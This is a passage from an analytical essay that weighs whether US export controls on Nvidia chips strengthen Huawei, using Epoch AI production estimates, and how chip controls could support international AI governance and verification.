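The two sides often have different export controls in mind. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China increases demand for Huawei's, while restrictions on lithography machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are. A government can adopt either policy without the other, so the premises of the argument should be assessed separately.

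*DeepSeek turned to Huawei because it could not buy enough Nvidia chips.* Both sides can largely accept this. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after the R2 attempt failed and was still looking for Nvidia chips in October 2026. But American rules were not the only cause. Chinese officials had reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend in early 2025, and Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell. Huang's supporters could answer that Beijing fears dependence on American chips because Washington has cut them off before. That may explain the speed of Beijing's campaign to replace foreign chips, but China had been trying to replace them since long before 2022.

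The captive market made Huawei stronger. On Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei nearly doubled its Ascend output in a year and could still raise its price by 60%. Epoch AI also describes a possible cycle in which export controls push more work onto Ascend, that work exposes faults in Huawei's software and chips, and the improvements attract more developers. American AI companies helped Nvidia improve CUDA and its chips in much the same way. DeepSeek's libraries and the Huawei engineers in its offices fit this description well and are the best evidence for Huang's side.

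However, Huawei already cannot keep up with demand. More orders can't produce more chips this year if there is no memory for them, though higher profits can pay for research and new factories later. Epoch AI also thinks the cycle is at an early stage and notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it.

*Export controls on chipmaking tools and memory keep Huawei far behind Nvidia.* Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled parts. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

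Critics can point out that the controls leaked. Huawei obtained TSMC's dies two years after the first chip restrictions, and Chinese buyers filled their warehouses with foreign memory before the HBM rules took effect. China is also learning to make its own. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 to 9 times. The product of the two is the total gap:

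- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100.

By this measure, Huawei catches up by a factor of two in two years but is still very far behind. Even with an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 12% to 18% as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia makes in 2028. These estimates involve a good deal of guesswork about yields and future chips, but Huawei would still be well behind if they were off by a factor of two or three.

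The claim that selling more Nvidia chips to China would weaken Huawei is the weakest part of the case against the export controls, at least for the next year or two. Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million AI chips and Huawei can make 1.5 million. If Nvidia sells them 600,000, they still want another 2.4 million, so Huawei still sells everything it makes. The imports would add to China's computing power almost one for one, though they would probably lower Huawei's prices and might draw some programmers back to Nvidia's CUDA software.

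Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. If Huawei's supply eventually catches up with demand, it will matter whether Chinese developers have spent the years until then writing software for Ascend or for Nvidia. TileLang makes this harder to predict because it works on both companies' chips. Through 2027, though, the controls probably deprive Chinese developers of far more computing power than Huawei gains from a captive market. Beijing shares responsibility for that loss, since it refused chips that Washington had approved.

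### Governing AI through chips

Some researchers and officials want to govern AI partly through chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors can also count chips more easily than data or programs. A government with power over these companies can block sales, attach conditions to them or require the chips to transmit their location.

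The new American rule on data centres applies this idea to the use of chips as well as their sale. It is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also makes it harder for chip factories to show that a design from an unapproved customer is not a restricted AI chip. That should make it more difficult to obtain dies as Huawei reportedly did through Sophgo.

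A separate Chinese supply would take Huawei's chips largely out of reach of such rules. Washington could not require an Ascend chip to report its location, and DeepSeek would not need an American licence to use a cluster in Inner Mongolia. Very few companies, mainly Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, would still provide the supply, but Beijing would have the power over them. An international limit on training large models would then need China's active cooperation.

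China could train large models outside American control long before it came close to Nvidia's total output. By Epoch AI's estimates, rules for Nvidia's chips alone would cover about 96% of the computing power that Nvidia and Huawei produce in 2026, but a limit on dangerous models has to cover individual training runs. Ten thousand 950DTs, less than 1% of the Ascend chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026, could do the arithmetic for V4-Pro's pre-training in 75 days at 15% utilisation if the run stayed stable.

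Verifying an agreement would also be difficult. Kessler's and Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four, and Epoch AI had to infer from two distributors' accounts that memory was smuggled. Outside estimates this uncertain could not show whether a country had hidden 10,000 chips. Any agreement would probably need inspections of factories and data centres, or access to their records.

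Exports of Ascend chips could weaken the American rules in other countries too. Malaysia, one of the markets Huawei is exploring, faces new licence requirements for Nvidia's chips. A Malaysian data centre that can't get an American licence would have more reason to buy from Huawei, despite Washington's warning that using Ascend chips may break export rules. For now, a shortage of Ascend chips in China limits how many Huawei could export.
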